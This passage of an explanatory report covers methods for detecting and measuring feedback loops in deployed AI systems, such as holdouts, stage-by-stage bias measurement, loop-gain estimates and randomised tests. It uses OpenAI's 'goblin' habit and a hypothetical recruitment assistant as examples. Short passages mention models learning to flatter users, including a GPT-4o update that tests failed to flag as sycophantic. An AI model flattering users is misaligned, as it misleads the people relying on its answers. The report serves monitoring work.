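OpenAI could have tested the inferred links directly by training one copy of the model without the Nerdy reward and another without the creature examples, but it reports neither experiment. It also says the habit may have started before GPT-5.1, so the reward may have strengthened a habit that already existed.

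The goblins did little harm, but the unusual word made the feedback loop easier to trace. A tendency to flatter users could pass from a reward to the fine-tuning data and on to the next model in the same way, but there would be no unusual word to search for. A single answer that mentioned a goblin would also pass any reasonable safety test. Even with a word that was easy to count, OpenAI took months to find the cause, and by then another model had started training.

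### Methods for finding a loop

Each of the main methods for detecting and tracing feedback loops can be used to answer a different question. OpenAI combined a count over time, a comparison between parts of the product, a paired test and a search of the training data.

| Method | What it needs | What it can show | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed test | The same questions and scoring for every version | Whether the model has changed | The model may have trained on the questions |
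| Measurement at every stage | Saved output from each step of the work | Where a bias enters or grows | Nobody records one of the steps |
| Holdout | People or cases that the model doesn't influence | The model's whole effect | The model influences them indirectly |
| Comparison with and without retraining on returned output | Two versions running side by side | How much the loop adds | The versions differ in other ways |
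| Logs of origin | The source and model version of each text | Which outputs came back | People copy or rewrite text outside the system |
| Simulation | Assumptions about how people respond | Which conditions could make a bias grow | The assumptions are wrong |
| Randomised test | Permission to change some outputs at random | Whether outputs affect later data | The effect is too small for the number of cases |

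A fixed test needs questions and answers from outside the loop. *Analysis of Hidden Feedback Loops in Continuous Machine Learning Systems* (Khritankov, 2021) simulates a website that estimates house prices. Buyers and sellers trusted the estimates, so many houses sold for roughly what the program had predicted, and those sales became its next training data. In every round, Khritankov tested the program on recent sales it hadn't trained on, which is normally good practice. Its score rose towards perfect because the prices had moved closer to the predictions. Sales from before the launch would have made a better test.

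The same effect can serve as a warning sign. Khritankov suggests keeping a simple baseline model and watching how well it predicts new data. If its predictions get more accurate although nobody has improved the model, the system may be making the world more predictable. *A Mathematical Model of the Hidden Feedback Loop Effect* (Veprikov, Afanasyev and Khritankov, 2024) describes two extremes, one in which prediction errors shrink towards zero because the data increasingly follow the predictions, and one in which the errors spread ever wider because the loop amplifies them. A company could run a similar check on text by keeping an old language model and testing whether it predicts new documents better each year. A calmer housing market or a new house style could also make the data more predictable, so better predictions are a reason to investigate but don't prove there is a loop.

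Simulation helps a team decide where to look for feedback loops. In the housing simulation, when fewer than half of users followed the estimates, the score didn't always approach perfect and sometimes fell. Khritankov therefore recommends checking how many people use a system's predictions and how closely they follow them.

Measuring every stage can reveal which part of a workflow to fix. Suppose a recruitment agency uses an assistant to draft summaries of candidates. Recruiters edit the drafts, and every quarter the agency selects some finished summaries and retrains the assistant on them. To measure bias, the agency compares how often summaries of equally qualified men and women recommend an interview. The gap is the men's rate minus the women's.

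| Stage | Gap between men and women | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries in the current training data | 5 points | – |
| The assistant's drafts | 8 points | +3 |
| Summaries after recruiters edit them | 6 points | −2 |
| Summaries selected for the next training round | 7 points | +1 |

If the agency tested only the drafts, it would miss the bias that its own selection adds. If it tested only the finished summaries, it wouldn't know that recruiters were removing part of the assistant's bias, and it might cut their editing time. The same candidates have to pass through every stage, because otherwise a change in the candidates could look like a change in bias.

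If the agency logged where each training summary came from, it could separate those that began as the assistant's drafts from those that people wrote alone, compare the gaps in the two sets, and retrain a copy of the assistant without the first set. OpenAI could find suspicious examples by searching for "goblin", but a keyword search would not find summaries that are slightly too cautious about women.

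### Working through a holdout

A holdout is especially useful when a system changes the outcomes it is trying to predict. Suppose a risk score identifies pregnant women who are likely to develop pre-eclampsia, a dangerous condition involving high blood pressure, and doctors prevent many of the cases. The new records show women with high-risk features who stayed well, so a score retrained on those records would rate similar women as safe. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) proposes retraining the score on a holdout, a group whose care it doesn't guide. A larger holdout makes the next score more accurate but leaves more people without the benefit of the current one, so the paper gives methods for finding the best size.

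The recruitment agency could ask randomly chosen recruiters to write all their summaries without the assistant. It should randomize by recruiter rather than by summary, because people can keep repeating a model's errors after they stop using it. Suppose the results over four quarters are as follows.

| Quarter | Gap with the assistant | Gap in the holdout | Excess | Rise in excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
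| 1 | 6.5 | 4.0 | 2.5 | – |
| 2 | 8.9 | 4.4 | 4.5 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 10.3 | 4.2 | 6.1 | 1.6 |
| 4 | 12.1 | 4.7 | 7.4 | 1.3 |

In the loop-gain formula, the new bias from outside is the same every round. Subtracting one round from the next removes it, so the agency can estimate the gain from the rises alone:

gain ≈ rise in excess this quarter / rise in excess last quarter

This gives 1.6/2.0 = 0.80 and then 1.3/1.6 = 0.81. If the gain stays at 0.8, the excess will level off at about 12.5 points.

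This estimate depends on the holdout. Without it, the agency would see the gap among the assistant's users rise by 2.4, 1.4 and 1.8 points. Its two estimates of the gain would be 0.58 and 1.29, so the loop would seem to be weakening in one quarter and growing uncontrollably in the next.

However, the excess may be growing partly because the assistant's developer keeps releasing more biased models. To isolate the loop's effect, as Weng and colleagues did in their restaurant simulation, the agency needs a third group of recruiters whose assistant gets the same updates but retrains only on summaries from the holdout. Suppose this group's gap in the fourth quarter is 7.3 points, which is 2.6 points above the holdout's. Then the loop accounts for 4.8 of the 7.4 points of excess, and the assistant would have caused the other 2.6 even if none of its output had returned to its training data. The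 agency would have to pay to train, test and maintain a second assistant.

### How many cases a holdout needs

The excess compares four percentages: men and women, with and without the assistant. To have an 80% chance of detecting an excess of size d at the usual 5% significance level, the agency needs roughly this many summaries for each percentage:

n = 7.85 × 4p(1 − p) / d²

Here p is the overall share of summaries that recommend an interview. The table assumes that p is about half and that half of all summaries come from the holdout. Detecting a rise from one quarter to the next requires doubling n because it compares eight percentages.

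| What the agency wants to detect | Summaries for each percentage | Total |
|---|---|---|
| An excess of 7.4 points | 1,400 | 5,700 |
| An excess of 2.5 points | 12,600 | 50,000 |
| A rise in the excess from 4.5 to 6.1 points | 61,000 | 490,000 |

If the holdout were only a tenth of the total, detecting an excess of 2.5 points would take about 140,000 summaries instead of 50,000. But only 14,000 of them would come from the holdout, compared with 25,000 before. Summaries by the same recruiter also tend to resemble each other, so the numbers needed in practice would be higher.

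Estimating the gain is harder still. Even with 245,000 summaries every quarter, the estimate of 0.8 from the first three quarters would have a standard error of about 0.45. The agency would know that its assistant increases bias but couldn't distinguish a gain of 0.8, at which the bias eventually levels off, from a gain of 1.1, at which it keeps growing. It would have to combine data from many more quarters or use a more sensitive method.

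### Measuring the gain with small random changes

Wager, Chamandy and colleagues (2013), in *Feedback Detection for Live Predictors*, developed a method for detecting feedback loops in a search engine. They were concerned about loops like one in which a program predicts which results are news and the search engine features them. More people then click on those results, and the clicks raise the program's confidence that they are news.

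The method adds a small random amount to each prediction before the system uses it, then checks whether the next prediction for the same item has moved in the same direction. Because the amount is random, only feedback can relate it to the next prediction. If adding 0.10 to predictions raises the next predictions for the same items by 0.03 on average, the gain is 0.3. Engineers don't need to know which path the feedback took, which is very useful in a company where many programs use each other's output.

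For a simple loop, the standard error of the estimated gain is

(natural spread of the next predictions / spread of the added noise) / √n

If the natural spread is five times that of the noise, 10,000 predictions give a standard error of 0.05. The agency's estimate was nine times less precise, even though it used far more data. Halving the noise would disturb users less but require four times as many predictions for the same precision.

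Wager and colleagues added artificial feedback to search-engine records, and the method recovered its general shape. They designed the method for a model that stays fixed while its inputs change, so it suits feature loops, where the output changes the record of a person or item. It could miss a loop that works through retraining, because if half the training examples push a shared model up and half push it down, the effects largely cancel. To detect that kind of loop, a developer would have to apply the random change to whole versions of the model, each with its own users and training data.

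### Tests for hidden loops

Many companies already use drift detectors, programs that raise an alarm when incoming data change. Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues point out in *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024) that these programs can't distinguish changes caused by the model from changes caused by something else. One detector in their simulations missed the feedback every time because it was designed to detect rising errors, and the feedback was making the model more accurate.

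Their alternative, CheckerBoard, replaces some of the model's predictions with a fixed pattern. For example, a bank might temporarily approve every loan application from one income band and refuse every one from the next, then swap the two. If applications from each band increase whenever the bank is approving them, its decisions are changing who applies. In simulations, CheckerBoard usually detected strong feedback even when the data were changing for other reasons. But it raised false alarms in up to 20% of the runs without feedback, and it failed on credit-card data where one of the two classes made up only 0.17% of cases. The bank would also have to knowingly make some wrong decisions.

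Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, propose a simpler test for outcome loops, in which a prediction affects the result. The tester assigns one of two predictions to each case at random and compares the results. This can happen before anyone trains a model. If the outcome occurs in a share a of one group and a share b of the other, their formula for the number of cases in each group is

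N = 3.84 × [2(a + b) − (a + b)²] / [2(a − b)²]

Suppose 10% of borrowers default when a lender labels them safe and 12% when it labels them risky. The formula gives 1,880 borrowers in each group, but at that size the average result only just reaches significance, so the lender would miss the effect about half the time. To have an 80% chance of finding it, the lender needs about 3,840 in each group.

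Gower-Winter and Krempl also tried the test on records from a Japanese fashion website that had placed some recommended items at random. They treated an item's position on the page as the prediction and a click as the outcome. Position had a tiny effect on clicks in the men's section, and with samples of 100,000 the test detected it only 52% of the time. They use the term "regions of indistinguishability" for combinations of effect size and sample size at which the test can't reliably detect an effect. The test can also miss a loop if a prediction helps one group and harms another, because the two effects may cancel in the overall figures. A positive result shows only that predictions affect outcomes, so someone still has to check whether those outcomes are used as training data.

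Feedback can make even a correct measurement look more certain than it is. Ordinary standard errors include only the chance error in the latest batch of data, not the errors from earlier rounds, which affected what that batch contained. Suppose every round adds the same amount of chance error and the loop gain is 0.8. In the long run, the true standard error is about 1.7 times the ordinary one, so an interval that should contain the right value 95% of the time contains it only 76% of the time.

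In *Statistical Inference under Performativity*, Gao, Wen and colleagues (2026) give a method for calculating wider intervals that include the inherited error. They tested it on simulated data, an education example and a language-model system that influences which answers it later learns from. In all three settings, ordinary intervals could miss the point where the model eventually settled far too often.

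They also show that repeated retraining settles if εβ/γ is below 1, where ε is how far the data move when the model changes, β is how strongly training responds to a change in the data, and γ is how sharply the training error rises on either side of the best model. This ratio is an upper bound on the loop gain, so a value above 1 doesn't prove that the loop runs away. The theory also assumes that training has a single best solution, which isn't true of large language models.

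### Obstacles in practice

A feedback loop can develop too slowly for the tests meant to catch it. Suppose a bias grows by 0.3 points with every release and the developer investigates any change of more than 1 point. Comparing each release with the first version will trigger an investigation at the fourth update, but comparing it with the previous release never will. Outcomes can also take years to appear. By the time a lender learns whether a borrower has defaulted, several newer models may have trained on incomplete records.

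Holdouts also tend to become contaminated. The agency's held-out recruiters may read summaries that colleagues wrote with the assistant, and copy their tone. Shared training data can also contaminate a holdout. *Tackling Interference Induced by Data Training Loops in A/B Tests* (2023) explains that companies often compare two recommendation models on separate groups of users but train both on everyone's data. Each model then learns from behaviour the other caused, so the control group no longer shows what would have happened without the new model. The paper proposes weighting the training data to reduce this problem.

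*BAFF* (2026) describes a way to measure the contamination in automated auctions for advertising space. The company first gives all its traffic to one reference model and removes other models' records from that model's training data. It then deliberately mixes the data, as an ordinary test would, and compares ways of sharing it. To reduce business risk, the researchers limited the reference model's training data to two days and the final comparison to three. That may be enough for auctions that happen constantly, but it would miss a bias that returns through quarterly retraining.

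Companies often change several things at once, as OpenAI did in the GPT-4o update that its tests failed to flag as sycophantic. To separate the effects of two changes, a developer needs four versions: one with neither change, one with each change alone, and one with both. Five changes would require 32 versions, so developers can realistically do this only for the changes most likely to create feedback loops, such as a new reward signal.

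The last obstacle is that the data may be split between organisations. The agency can see which candidates get interviews but not how the model is trained, and the developer can see the training but not the interviews. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller et al., 2026) notes that developers may not know how people use their models unless deployers monitor this and share their findings. Privacy law and promises to business customers can prevent the sharing of logs. This matters for legal duties like Article 15(4) of the EU's AI Act, which makes the provider responsible for feedback loops that a deployer may be better placed to see. Sharing summary figures could help. For example, the agency could calculate the gap between men and women after each update and send the developer only that number and the sample size.

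### Guidance on monitoring after release

Rao and colleagues wrote their report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which published it in March 2026. It draws on 87 papers and three workshops with about 200 outside experts and specialists from more than ten federal agencies. The report sets out problems for researchers and companies to solve but doesn't prescribe tests or limits. Workshop participants said they lacked trusted standards for monitoring and often didn't know what to measure.

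The report divides monitoring into six categories: functionality, operations, human factors, security, compliance and large-scale impacts. A feedback loop can cross several of them. At the recruitment agency, the same loop might change the assistant's drafts, how recruiters write and who gets interviews. If a different team monitors each category, each team might notice one small change without connecting it to the other two.

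Under human factors, Rao and colleagues identify a lack of research on feedback loops between people and AI. They use "feedback loop" broadly, and much of their discussion is about getting users' comments back to developers. They also recommend comparing tests from before release with results from real use, which would help find loops in the narrower sense if both use the same measure.

Companies have published some results of this kind of monitoring. OpenAI tracked creature words such as "goblin" across several models, and Meta tracked emojis and positive sentiment over 15 versions of its character chatbot. Creature words and emojis are easy to count, and neither company's account includes an estimate of loop gain. To trace a bias between groups of people, a developer would also have to publish the gap on the same test after every release, along with the gap in a group that the model hadn't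 influenced.
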